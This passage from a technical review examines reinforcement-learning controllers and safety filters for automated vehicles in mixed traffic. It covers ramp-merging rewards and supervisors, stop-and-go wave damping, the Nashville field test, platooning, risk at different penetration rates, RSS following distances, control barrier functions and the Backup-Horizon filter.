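The formula can reward a car for slowing down even when its gap is already comfortable. If the same car slows to 15 m/s and its gap stays at 45 m, its speed reward falls to 0.25 but its headway reward rises to 3.7, which increases the total to 3.9. *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru, 2026) uses a reward without this problem for a learned car-following controller. This reward is highest when the gap equals a minimum distance plus the car's speed multiplied by a chosen time, and it falls if the gap is larger or smaller. A separate penalty applies only when time to collision drops below a threshold, so the controller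 gains nothing from increasing a time to collision that is already safe.

A motorway car that slows to let in a ramp car may lose a little reward, while the ramp car avoids a penalty of up to 4 per step. Chen and colleagues therefore trained each car on the average of its own reward and those of its neighbours. With two cars in the average, half of the ramp car's gain counts towards the reward of the car that made room. They also tried averaging over all the automated cars, which worked in light and medium traffic but failed in dense traffic, where a car's reward depended too little on its own actions.

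Human drivers earn no reward in this scheme, and the headway term counts only the gap in front of the automated car. If an automated car merges from the ramp 10 m ahead of a human driver, it is not penalized for the short gap behind it unless the two collide. A designer could fix this by adding the follower's headway to the reward.

When Chen and colleagues added more through lanes, the cars began changing lanes frequently and needlessly because the reward did not penalize it. They then added a penalty for every lane change.

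### The priority-based supervisor

A large collision penalty makes crashes less likely but does not rule them out, so a supervisor checks each action before the car carries it out. The supervisor is a simple safety filter, without the mathematical guarantees that formal filters are designed to provide.

With six automated cars and five actions each, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, too many to check at every step. The supervisor instead deals with one car at a time, starting with the most urgent. A car's priority is the sum of three scores, plus a tiny random number to break ties:

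- 0.5 if it is on the merging lane
- the fraction of the ramp it has covered
- the headway term with its sign reversed, so that a shorter gap scores higher

A ramp car that has covered 80 m of a 100 m ramp, with a headway of exactly 1.2 s, scores 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3. A motorway car at 25 m/s with a 20 m gap scores 0.41, so the ramp car goes first. The motorway car would go first only if its gap were below about 8 m.

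The supervisor predicts the paths of the chosen car and its neighbours over the next few steps. For human-driven cars, it uses a model of driver behaviour. For automated cars, it uses the approved action if it has already checked the car, and otherwise repeats the car's last action. If two paths come too close, the supervisor replaces the chosen car's action with the one that gives the largest minimum gap over the predicted steps. It then moves on to the next car.

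Chen and colleagues suggest running the supervisor on a roadside computer that observes the human-driven cars and receives each automated car's proposed action by radio. In dense traffic the calculation took 28 ms, well within the 200 ms between actions. The communication link could be a bigger obstacle, since with delays as long as the worst at Tongji University, an approved action would arrive after the car needed it.

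The table shows collision rates after training, by how far ahead the supervisor looks.

| Supervisor's prediction | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 0 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 3 steps (0.6 s) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| 6 steps (1.2 s) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 8 steps (1.6 s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps (2.0 s) | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 14 steps (2.8 s) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

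A short prediction may reveal a conflict only when no safe action remains, while a long one accumulates errors about the human drivers, which may lead the supervisor to reject good actions. The eight-step version also raised the average speed from 20.3 to 24.1 m/s in medium traffic and from 21.7 to 22.7 m/s in dense traffic.

Most of the safety gain comes from the supervisor. Without it, the new policy had a collision rate of 0.16 in dense traffic, hardly better than the best of three other learned methods, whose rates ranged from 0.18 to 0.52. The zero collision rates also come from few tests. If there were 90 runs in total, 30 for each of three random seeds, a system that collides in 3 per cent of merges would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing them all without a collision.

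The weight that the reward places on collisions still matters when a supervisor is used. In medium traffic, reducing it from 200 to 10 gave a collision rate of 0.1. The supervisor was probably running in that test, since the results for a weight of 200 exactly match those of the supervised system.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The supervisor has an advantage that it would not have on a real road. It predicts human drivers with the same two models that the simulator uses to move them, apart from 5 per cent random noise in their acceleration and steering. One of these models, MOBIL, makes a driver change lanes when the move is safe and allows faster acceleration. The other, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), sets the acceleration. Piccoli (2023), in *Control of multi-agent systems*, gives it in this form:

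$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *v* is the driver's speed, *v*₀ the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, *a* the maximum acceleration and *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead. The usual formula for the desired gap *s*\* is

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

where *s*₀ is the gap when stationary, *T* the preferred time gap, Δ*v* the closing speed and *b* a comfortable braking rate.

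For example, a driver is travelling at 25 m/s and wants to travel at 30 m/s, with *a* = 1 m/s², *s*₀ = 2 m and *T* = 1.5 s. If the car ahead is also travelling at 25 m/s, the desired gap is 39.5 m. At an actual gap of 60 m, the driver accelerates at only 0.08 m/s². If another car cuts in at the same speed and reduces the gap to 20 m, the formula gives braking of 3.4 m/s².

Unless the simulator adds noise, every driver with these settings brakes immediately and by exactly this amount. A policy can learn to exploit that regularity. Suppose a merging car enters 10 m ahead of a human driver and travels 5 m/s slower. The simulated driver responds at once, so steady braking at 1.25 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. A real driver who takes 1.5 s to react has 2.5 m left and must brake at 5 m/s², and one who takes 2 s hits the merging car.

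In the simulator, this cut-in from the ramp in front of a human driver always ends safely. The policy avoids the growing penalty for staying on the ramp and receives no penalty for reducing the driver's headway, so training may reinforce the manoeuvre. Engineers wouldn't see the problem in a low simulated collision rate, but they could look for it by recording how hard the human-driven cars have to brake after each merge, and by training with drivers who react late or refuse to yield.

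Chen and colleagues also tested model predictive control, which had a collision rate of 0.40 in dense traffic. They attribute this partly to the controller's internal model not exactly matching the simulator, a mismatch that matters more as the number of cars increases. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) similarly reports that a controller with a formal safety filter may fail to protect a human-driven car if its model of the driver is inaccurate.

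Chen and colleagues acknowledge that MOBIL was a poor match for this road. It does not account for the end of the merging lane, so its simulated drivers sometimes wait on the ramp unnecessarily. A policy trained with them rarely encounters drivers who speed up to claim a gap.

### Smoothing stop-and-go waves

Away from the ramp, an automated car can still influence the human drivers behind it through its speed. In dense traffic, one driver brakes lightly, the next brakes a little harder, and after a dozen cars somebody stops. This creates a stop-and-go wave that travels backwards along the road. Engineers call a line of vehicles string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from one vehicle to the next.

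In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested whether one car could stop stop-and-go waves. They put 21 or 22 cars on a circular track 260 m around and told the drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush hour, without letting gaps open. Waves appeared within three minutes in all three experiments. One car was then driven differently. A person always steered this car, so it was not a Level 4 automated vehicle, and engineers designed its speed controllers by hand.

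The first controller, FollowerStopper, holds a chosen speed while the gap is safe. When both cars travel at the same speed, it starts to slow the car when the gap falls below 6 m and commands a stop below 4.5 m. If the gap is closing at 3 m/s, those distances grow to 15 m and 7.5 m. In the second experiment, a trained driver did the same job using the speedometer. The third used a controller that aimed for the car's average speed over the previous 38 s, roughly one lap. Each cell in the table below gives the value during the first wave, then the value in the best interval under control.

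| Measure, all cars | FollowerStopper | Trained driver | Speed-averaging controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed variation (m/s) | 3.31 → 0.64 | 2.36 → 1.19 | 3.85 → 1.74 |
| Fuel (litres per 100 km) | 24.6 → 14.1 | 21.8 → 17.0 | 29.0 → 20.9 |
| Hard braking (events per vehicle per km) | 8.58 → 0.12 | 9.50 → 2.27 | 9.66 → 2.47 |
| Throughput (vehicles per hour) | 1,827 → 2,085 | 1,828 → 2,008 | 1,755 → 1,711 |

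The trained driver's results show that driving style matters more than whether a person or a computer controls the car. They are also the best evidence that the controlled car caused the change. When the driver went back to ordinary driving, speed variation returned to 2.25 m/s and fuel use to 21.6 litres per 100 km, close to their starting values.

Comparing the best interval with the first wave overstates how well the controllers worked overall, because their performance varied with the setting. FollowerStopper worked best at 7.5 m/s. At 8.0 m/s, it drove slightly faster than the traffic and repeatedly had to slow for the car ahead, which brought the wave back.

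A ring also makes the task easier. The controlled car was only one in 21, or 4.8 per cent, but it met the same wave on every lap, and no other car could overtake it or move into the gap ahead. *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with a line of cars, where a much higher share was needed. Six automated cars clearly reduced the growth of speed oscillations in a line of 10 vehicles but had no significant effect in lines of 13 and 20. These cars kept a constant time gap of 1.5 s, whereas the controllers on the ring were designed to absorb waves. The same share of automated vehicles can therefore have very different effects, depending on how they follow the vehicle ahead.

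Some automated systems may make waves worse. Zheng and colleagues cite tests in which commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead, was string unstable, meaning that speed changes grew as they passed back along a line of cars. Their own experiment also found a trade-off between stability and traffic flow, which rose as the share of automated cars fell.

### The Nashville test

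From 14 to 18 November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium tested the idea on a public motorway, Interstate 24 near Nashville. Temple University (2023) describes 100 cars with modified adaptive cruise control driving on a four-mile stretch during the morning rush hour, while about 300 cameras tracked the traffic. The team collected 3,800 hours of driving data. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, all the cars were Nissan Rogues, but INFORMS (2023) also lists Toyota and Cadillac models. If the fleet was mixed, the controllers had to work with different brakes and engines.

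Several controllers took part, and some of them were learned. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe moving reinforcement-learning controllers from simulation to the road in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a controller trained on trajectories recorded in real traffic. Recordings suit traffic smoothing better than merging because a car ahead usually drives much the same whatever its follower does, so it matters less that a recorded car cannot respond.

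The most direct evidence comes from a hand-designed controller. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) report in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* that a single car using it in one of four lanes reduced speed oscillations and the differences in speed between vehicles. Roadside cameras recorded every vehicle, so the measurements include human drivers who had no part in the experiment.

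The evidence on fuel use is weaker. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (2025), a tutorial, says the team reported lower energy use for all drivers but gives no figure. brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a Berkeley research post, puts the saving at 15 to 20 per cent for traffic around the controlled cars. That figure may not hold for the motorway as a whole.

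Neither the ring-road results nor these Nashville figures measure an effect on collisions. Fewer hard braking events should mean fewer chances of a rear-end crash, but five mornings of driving are too few to detect a change in crashes. Even at an average of 60 km/h, 3,800 hours of driving covers only 228,000 km. At one crash per million kilometres, about 0.2 crashes would be expected over that distance, so halving the crash rate would be undetectable.

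Interstate 24 now also has a learned system that influences drivers through road signs. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy trained to set the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles of the motorway. Each gantry is an agent, and all of them share one neural network, as the cars do in Chen and colleagues' method. The reward favours slowing traffic gradually ahead of a queue. In training, the team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would obey the signs. The system went live on 8 March 2024 and had made about 10 million decisions by the end of April, up to 98 per cent of them without intervention from its safety rules.

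That deployment is much larger than the five-day test, but the 98 per cent figure measures how often the policy satisfied the operating rules, not how many crashes it prevented. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which injury crashes fell by 18 per cent and rear-end collisions by 20 per cent after variable speed limits were introduced. Most variable speed limit systems use fixed rules, so it is unclear whether learning adds to the benefit.

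### Platoons with unconnected vehicles

A platoon is a group of vehicles that drive close together and coordinate their speeds, usually by radio. In most designs, an older car without a radio splits the platoon in two. In *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the older car in the group. A connected automated car next to it measures the older car's speed and position and broadcasts them to the other members.

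Every unconnected vehicle in the platoon needs a connected automated car directly ahead of or behind it, so at most two unconnected vehicles can drive in a row. An unconnected vehicle also cannot be first or last in the platoon. Its human driver receives no instructions and drives as usual. If the other vehicles can no longer observe it, the platoon breaks up and its members regroup, a step that becomes critical when communication fails.

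Letting every eligible vehicle join a platoon increases road capacity but produces very long platoons, in which disturbances can grow. Qin and colleagues therefore trained a policy that decides when a connected vehicle should join or leave one. Its reward weights capacity and stability equally, with a large penalty for losing too much capacity. In training, average platoon length fell by about a quarter, to 5.8 vehicles. Capacity fell 4.6 per cent, from 2,217 to 2,115 vehicles per hour, and a stability score improved from −2.15 to −1.55. The score is still negative, so standard theory predicts that small disturbances will grow in such traffic.

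To test safety, Qin and colleagues simulated 100 vehicles travelling at 20 m/s and made the first one brake at 1 m/s² for three seconds. They measured inverse time to collision, which rises as a collision gets closer. When 10 per cent of the vehicles were connected and automated, the learned policy reduced the peak of the fleet's average inverse time to collision by 53 per cent compared with conventional platoons, and by 23 per cent compared with platoons that admit every vehicle.

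The 53 per cent reduction is weak evidence of fewer crashes because the traffic was never close to one. Even in conventional platoons, the highest inverse time to collision for any vehicle was 0.0562 per second, equivalent to a time to collision of 17.8 s, far above the usual 1.5 s threshold. Peak fuel consumption fell by at most 1.9 per cent.

The "10 per cent" scenario also includes another 40 per cent of vehicles that are automated but unconnected, so half of the traffic is automated. The simulated road has one lane, so no vehicle changes lanes. The simulation also assumes that platoons form instantly and that sensing and communication are perfect. A sudden cut-in between two platoon members would be a harder test than gentle braking at the front.

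Kumar and colleagues' results also concern flow and fuel. Replacing all the simulated human drivers with learned controllers raised road capacity by 7.5 per cent. Fuel efficiency improved by 29 per cent above 50 km/h but by only 2 per cent below it. The simulated human drivers followed a formula, the IDM, so the gains over real drivers may be larger or smaller.

### How risk changes with the penetration rate

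Studies disagree about how conflicts change as automated vehicles become more common. *Optimizing Multi-Lane Intersection Performance in Mixed Autonomy Environments* (2025) found fewer safety violations at a junction at every share of connected automated vehicles it simulated. Compared with traffic without these vehicles, violations were 9.3 per cent lower at a 20 per cent share and 13.0 per cent lower at 40 per cent, with no further reduction at larger shares. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* placed one to ten human-driven cars between two automated ones, so the automated share ranged from 67 down to 17 per cent. The vehicles met the safety condition throughout, as long as the controller had an accurate driver model.

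*Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) found that in simulated roadworks, conflicts between vehicles and total conflicts increased with the share of automated vehicles, while single-vehicle conflicts decreased. The automated cars in this study hand control back to a person when the system can't cope. The way drivers took over and the threshold at which the system disengaged both affected conflicts between vehicles more than the share of automated vehicles did.

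A third result is no change. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) tested 63 people in a driving simulator with different shares of automated trucks around them. They had between 2.9 and 3.4 rear-end conflicts per 100 km at every share, with no sign of a trend (*p* = 0.98). With only 113 conflicts in total, the test could have missed a modest effect. The layout of the dedicated lane for automated vehicles may have mattered more. Drivers had 1.5 conflicts per 100 km with the longest lane and 4.9 when the lane coincided with the section where traffic weaves in and out, although the overall comparison of layouts fell just short of statistical significance.

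None of these studies finds that risk peaks at a low share of automated vehicles and then declines. The roadworks study comes closest to a warning about early deployment, since its total conflicts rise as the first automated vehicles are introduced. A peak is still plausible, and a simple calculation shows what would produce one.

Suppose a human driver following another human driver has a conflict rate of 1, and an automated vehicle following anyone has a rate of 0.6. Let *r* be the rate for a human driver following an automated vehicle. If a share *p* of vehicles is automated and the traffic mixes at random, the average rate is

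$$R(p) = (1-p)^2 + r\,p(1-p) + 0.6\,p$$

| Automated share | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If people follow automated vehicles as safely as they follow each other, risk falls steadily as the share of automated vehicles grows. If they have twice as many conflicts behind automated vehicles, risk rises at first and drops below its starting level only when more than 60 per cent of vehicles are automated. If they have 1.4 times as many (*r* = 1.4), risk barely changes up to a 20 per cent share, and a small experiment would probably find no effect.

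A simulation that gives human drivers the same IDM settings behind every vehicle leaves out any change in how people follow an automated one. It therefore tends to predict a steady benefit from automated vehicles, provided that they drive well. The roadworks study also drops the assumption that they drive well, because a hurried or late takeover can make the automated vehicle the source of the conflict. In the calculation, the 0.6 might become 1.2, and total risk would then rise with the share of automated vehicles even if *r* were 1.

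Measurements of real traffic give mixed evidence on *r*. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, 2024) analysed encounters at junctions without signals and found that automated vehicles kept larger safety margins. Their caution could still surprise human drivers and create unsafe situations, which would raise *r*. However, people behaved more consistently around automated vehicles than around other human drivers, which could lower it. Waymo and Lyft vehicles differed noticeably, so a single value of *r* for all manufacturers would be wrong.

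*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) concludes that the share of automated vehicles cannot by itself describe mixed traffic, because clustering determines how often each kind of vehicle follows the other. Clustering also affects the risk calculation. With *r* = 2 and a 40 per cent share of automated vehicles, random mixing gives an average rate of 1.08. If the automated vehicles all drive in a few long groups, hardly any human drivers follow one, and the rate falls to about 0.84.

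## Limiting a learned controller to safe actions

Automated vehicles reduce risk in mixed traffic only if they drive well, and reinforcement learning cannot ensure that they do. Engineers therefore put a safety filter between the learned policy and the car's controls. The filter checks each proposed action and changes any that would break a safety condition. Its effectiveness depends on the assumptions built into it about the car, the road and other drivers.

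### Why a collision penalty gives no guarantee

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a learned policy will include manoeuvres with a small chance of collision if the gain is large enough. Suppose a quick merge earns 2 points more than waiting, and a collision loses 200. Merging raises the average reward whenever the chance of a collision is below 2/200, or 1 per cent. A penalty of 10,000 lowers that threshold to 0.02 per cent but does not remove it. Yin, Kasmi and Farhi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic*, used a collision penalty of 10,000 and a success bonus of 100. Their best learned controller still had collisions, though in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts.

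A policy also learns only from what happens in training. If a dangerous situation arises once in ten million steps and training lasts one million, the policy will probably never encounter it, and the size of the penalty makes no difference. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) call such penalties soft constraints. They add that a reward may omit a detail that the policy exploits, and that a policy trained with the right reward can still fail in unfamiliar situations. Learning from penalties also requires collisions during training, which rules it out on a public road.

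### Masking, replacing or adjusting an action

Krasowski and colleagues sort filters with hard guarantees by how they handle an unsafe action. Suppose a policy chooses among five accelerations, and the filter calculates that the car must brake at 0.6 m/s² or harder.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
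| After masking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Masking removes the unsafe actions before the policy selects one and rescales the remaining probabilities. Replacement acts after the policy has selected an action. If that action is unsafe, such as an acceleration of +1, the filter substitutes one that is known to be safe, often full braking. Projection substitutes the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal, which is −0.6 if the car's acceleration can take any value.

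Masking needs a good list of safe actions at every step, which can take too long to compute. Replacement is the simplest to build because it needs only a check of the proposed action and one dependable fallback, but the fallback may brake much harder than the situation requires. The merging supervisor described earlier uses replacement. Projection keeps each change small but requires solving an optimisation problem at every step. It also tends to leave the car at the edge of what the filter permits, where an error in the filter's model matters most.

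Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on a balancing pendulum and a small simulated drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms. Penalising the policy each time the filter intervened helped further. Neither task has passengers or a car following behind, so an abrupt correction is less harmful there than sudden full braking is on a road.

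Whichever method engineers choose, the filter needs a model that covers everything the real car and the surrounding traffic might do. The filter may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

### Penalties and a shield in platoon joining

Yin and colleagues compared penalties with an external filter, which they call a safety shield, on a simulated two-lane motorway. The inner lane was reserved for connected automated cars, while half the traffic in the outer lane was human-driven. Connected automated cars in the outer lane tried to join the back of a platoon in the inner lane. Every half-second, the learned controller selected either a lane change or one of five accelerations.

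In one version, the reward included a penalty of 100 for joining with a time to collision (TTC) below 2 s, and one of 50 for letting the TTC fall below 1 s while staying in lane. The other version dropped these penalties from training and used the shield to block any lane change with a TTC below 2 s and any speed adjustment with a TTC below 1 s. The table gives the shield's results with 2,000 vehicles an hour in the platoon lane, where joining was hardest. The ranges cover four levels of traffic in the outer lane.

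| Learning method, with shield | Joined | Collided | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 91.6–93.7% | 0.0% | 6.1–8.3% |
| Double DQN | 95.5–97.1% | 0.0% | 2.8–4.3% |
| PPO | 94.4–96.9% | 0.0–0.1% | 2.8–5.2% |

DQN and Double DQN estimate the value of each action and pick the highest, whereas PPO adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly. With penalties but no shield, PPO joined a platoon successfully in more than 97.5 per cent of attempts and collided in fewer than 1 per cent. Adding the shield to PPO therefore prevented at most one collision per hundred attempts, but also roughly one to three successful joins. This trade-off is worthwhile because a car that fails to join a platoon just stays in its lane. On a ramp that is about to end, a car that fails to merge has to stop, so failures caused by the same shield would be much more serious.

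For the other two methods, the shield was better even for efficiency. With penalties, their success rates dropped below 90 per cent in this traffic, mostly because the cars joined in the wrong place or never joined. Yin and colleagues tested the shield only on policies trained without the TTC penalties, so their results do not show whether combining the two would work better.

The shield would let a car pull in 3 m ahead of another at the same speed, since their time to collision is then infinite. The low collision rates don't show this weakness. In this simulation, the cars in the platoon lane were all automated and could open the gap afterwards, but a human driver might not do so in time.

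### The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

A minimum distance deals with this weakness. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes one as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from Mobileye. The paper starts from the legal duty to take reasonable care and turns rules such as "do not hit someone from behind" into formulas.

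The following distance has to cover a specific worst case. The leader brakes as hard as the model allows. The follower accelerates throughout its response time, then brakes at the lowest rate that the model requires of it. The minimum gap between the bumpers is

$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right]_+$$

where *v*ᵣ is the speed of the rear car, *v*ᶠ the speed of the front car, *ρ* the response time and *a* the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b*ᵣ or harder, and the front car brakes at no more than *b*ᶠ. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

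For example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response time, it covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21² / 8 = 55.1 m to stop, while the leader stops in 20² / 16 = 25 m. The minimum following distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m.

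If the gap falls below this distance, the follower must start braking within its response time, at 4 m/s² or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because the formula allows for both cars stopping, a follower that obeys this rule stops behind the leader. The same argument applies again each time the gap becomes safe, so the proof covers a whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified these distance rules, including a version for cars that meet head-on, where both must brake.

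RSS treats two cars as in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it, as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains. A car alongside in the next lane therefore triggers no response until it drifts too close. With several cars nearby, the software can calculate a limit for each one and apply the strictest, which keeps the calculation fast.

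The proof holds only as long as its numbers do. Each row below changes the example in one respect.

| Change | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Leader could stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Follower can count on 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Follower can count on only 3 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| Response time of 1.0 s | 56.5 m |
| Both cars at 30 m/s | 79.1 m |

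The follower's own brakes make the largest difference to the safe gap, and the manufacturer can measure them best. The leader's brakes are harder to know, but a connected leader could report its braking limit. If that limit were 6 m/s², the follower could safely drive 8.3 m closer. An older car without a radio can't report its limit, so the follower has to assume one.

Delay counts as response time. If some of the driving software runs on a server outside the car, as in the offloaded services that the 2026 extension of RSS covers, an extra 100 ms adds 3.2 m to the minimum distance. The car covers 2 m of that at its current speed, and the rest comes from the formula's assumption that it keeps accelerating during the delay. Adding the longest delay measured at Tongji University, 694 ms, would raise the minimum distance from 40.4 to 63 m.

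Both braking rates depend on the road's grip. If rain cuts them to 3 m/s² for the follower and 6 m/s² for the leader, the distance grows to 50.4 m. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) tested what happens when a safety filter assumes the wrong grip. The filter computes in advance the states from which a car can still stay safe. With a true friction coefficient of 0.72, the car broke its safety limits in 73 per cent of trials when the filter assumed 0.92, and in 17 per cent when it assumed 0.52. But when the true grip was close to the filter's reference value, overestimates and underestimates did about equal harm.

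### Control barrier functions and limited brakes

RSS tells a car when to start responding. A control barrier function also limits how quickly the car may approach that point. The function, *h*, is a safety margin that is zero or positive in safe states. In discrete time, the filter permits an action only if

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that the car may use up in one step. (It has nothing to do with the γ that discounts later rewards.) With γ = 0.2, a margin of 30 m may shrink to 24 m in the next step, then to 19.2 m and 15.4 m. It keeps getting smaller but never becomes negative. A small γ makes the car slow down early, and γ = 1 lets it use the whole margin at once.

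That reasoning assumes that some permitted action exists at every step, but with limited brakes there may be none. Suppose a car at 20 m/s approaches a stationary lorry, *h* is the remaining distance beyond a small clearance, γ is 0.2 and the filter acts every 0.1 s. The car covers 2 m per step, so the condition allows it to hold its speed as long as a fifth of *h* is at least 2 m, which means *h* is at least 10 m. If it holds its speed at exactly 10 m, 8 m remain. The condition then allows it to cover only 1.6 m in the next step, but even at full braking of 6 m/s² it covers 1.97 m, so no action satisfies the condition. The car needs 33 m to stop and uses up the remaining 8 m while still travelling at 17 m/s.

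Choosing a smaller γ can fix this example. With γ = 0.03, the car never needs to brake harder than 6 m/s², but it starts braking 67 m away, twice its stopping distance, and then creeps towards the lorry ever more slowly.

A better solution is to subtract the stopping distance from the margin. At 20 m/s, a lorry 50 m away then leaves a margin of 50 − 33 = 17 m. With γ = 0.2, the filter requires braking from about 43 m, which is early enough to be safe without stopping traffic needlessly early. Full braking leaves this margin unchanged, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the car uses up distance. The filter can therefore always permit at least one action, full braking.

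### The Backup-Horizon filter

Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, calculate the stopping margin on a roundabout by prediction, because no short formula gives it for curved lanes and several moving cars. Their Backup-Horizon filter works out what would happen if the car applied a proposed action for one step, then braked as hard as possible while steering along its lane until it stopped. Xu et al. assume that the other vehicles also brake to a stop.

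The backup value is the smallest clearance along this prediction. The filter applies the barrier condition to that value instead of the present gap, and picks the permitted action closest to the policy's proposal. If the braking plan is safe now, braking remains permitted at every later step. The method also uses each car's exact rectangular outline. Many earlier filters used circles or other approximations, which can make a narrow lane look blocked.

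Each car does its own calculation and broadcasts its state and route once per step. Any two nearby cars split the amount by which their predicted gap may shrink, and the car that is approaching the other gets the larger share. Neither car's calculation requires knowing what action the other will choose.

Xu and colleagues tested the filter in simulation on maps of a roundabout and a junction without signals in Aachen, Germany, with 16 vehicles on the first and 12 on the second. They chose ten learned policies because they collided often, and ran each filter 60 times, for one simulated minute per run. The table shows selected results.

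| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 vehicle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition, same vehicle outlines | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier work | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Backup prediction with a fixed horizon | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Replacement by full braking | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
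| Backup-Horizon | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

Every collision under a one-step filter happened after the filter had run out of permitted actions, as in the lorry example. The last two rows are more relevant to choosing a method. Replacing unsafe actions with full braking was just as safe and let almost as many vehicles through, but it switched to full braking 20 times as often. A human driver following such a car would face far more sudden stops.

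The filter took 12.6 ms of the 100 ms available per step. A central version that solved the problem for all vehicles together took more than 100 ms with 20 or more vehicles.

Xu and colleagues also turned the backup value into a training reward. Policies trained with it collided 0.05 times per km on the map where they had trained, against 0.86 for policies trained with a TTC penalty. The benefit carried over only partly to another map, where the figures were 0.59 and 1.27. When the policies were trained with the filter switched on, no car collided during training, and their collision rate without the filter fell from 0.89 to 0.04 per km, because the reward also penalised them whenever the filter had to correct them.

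*Beyond Safety Filtering* (Xu and Alrifaee, 2026), an earlier study by two members of the team, used barrier values only as a reward. At a simulated junction, this reward led to the best overall score of the three compared and needed less tuning. But the score added one point for each car that got through and subtracted one for each collision, so a policy could offset a collision by getting one more car through. Training a policy with this reward may reduce how often a safety filter has to act, but it can't replace the filter.

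### Replaying the recorded roundabout

For the last test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout, with 1,213 cars and 51 vans that drove 115 km in total. For each of the 1,264 recorded vehicles, a simulated car entered at the same time and place and followed the same route, controlled by a learned policy with the Backup-Horizon filter. There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell from 12.0 to 10.3 s, but the ride was about four times as jerky. Only 2.0 per cent of the simulated cars stopped before entering, compared with 13.8 per cent of the human drivers.

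The result provides little evidence about mixed traffic because the replay replaced every human driver. The recorded drivers supplied starting points and routes but never had to react to an automated car. Xu and colleagues list mixed traffic, pedestrians and cyclists as future work. The replay also covered only 115 km, with no collisions, which is far too short to compare crash rates.

The cars saved time by entering closer in front of circulating cars, which makes the replacement more important. A human driver had a 50% chance of entering ahead of a circulating car that was 3.89 s away, while the filtered policies had the same chance at 1.39 s. The filter ignores right of way and accepts any entry that it calculates to be safe, even if the circulating car has to brake. In one example, that car slowed from 8.8 to about 3 m/s. At 8.8 m/s, a car 1.39 s away is 12.2 m from the merging point,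 and a human driver with a one-second reaction time would cover 8.8 m of that before braking.

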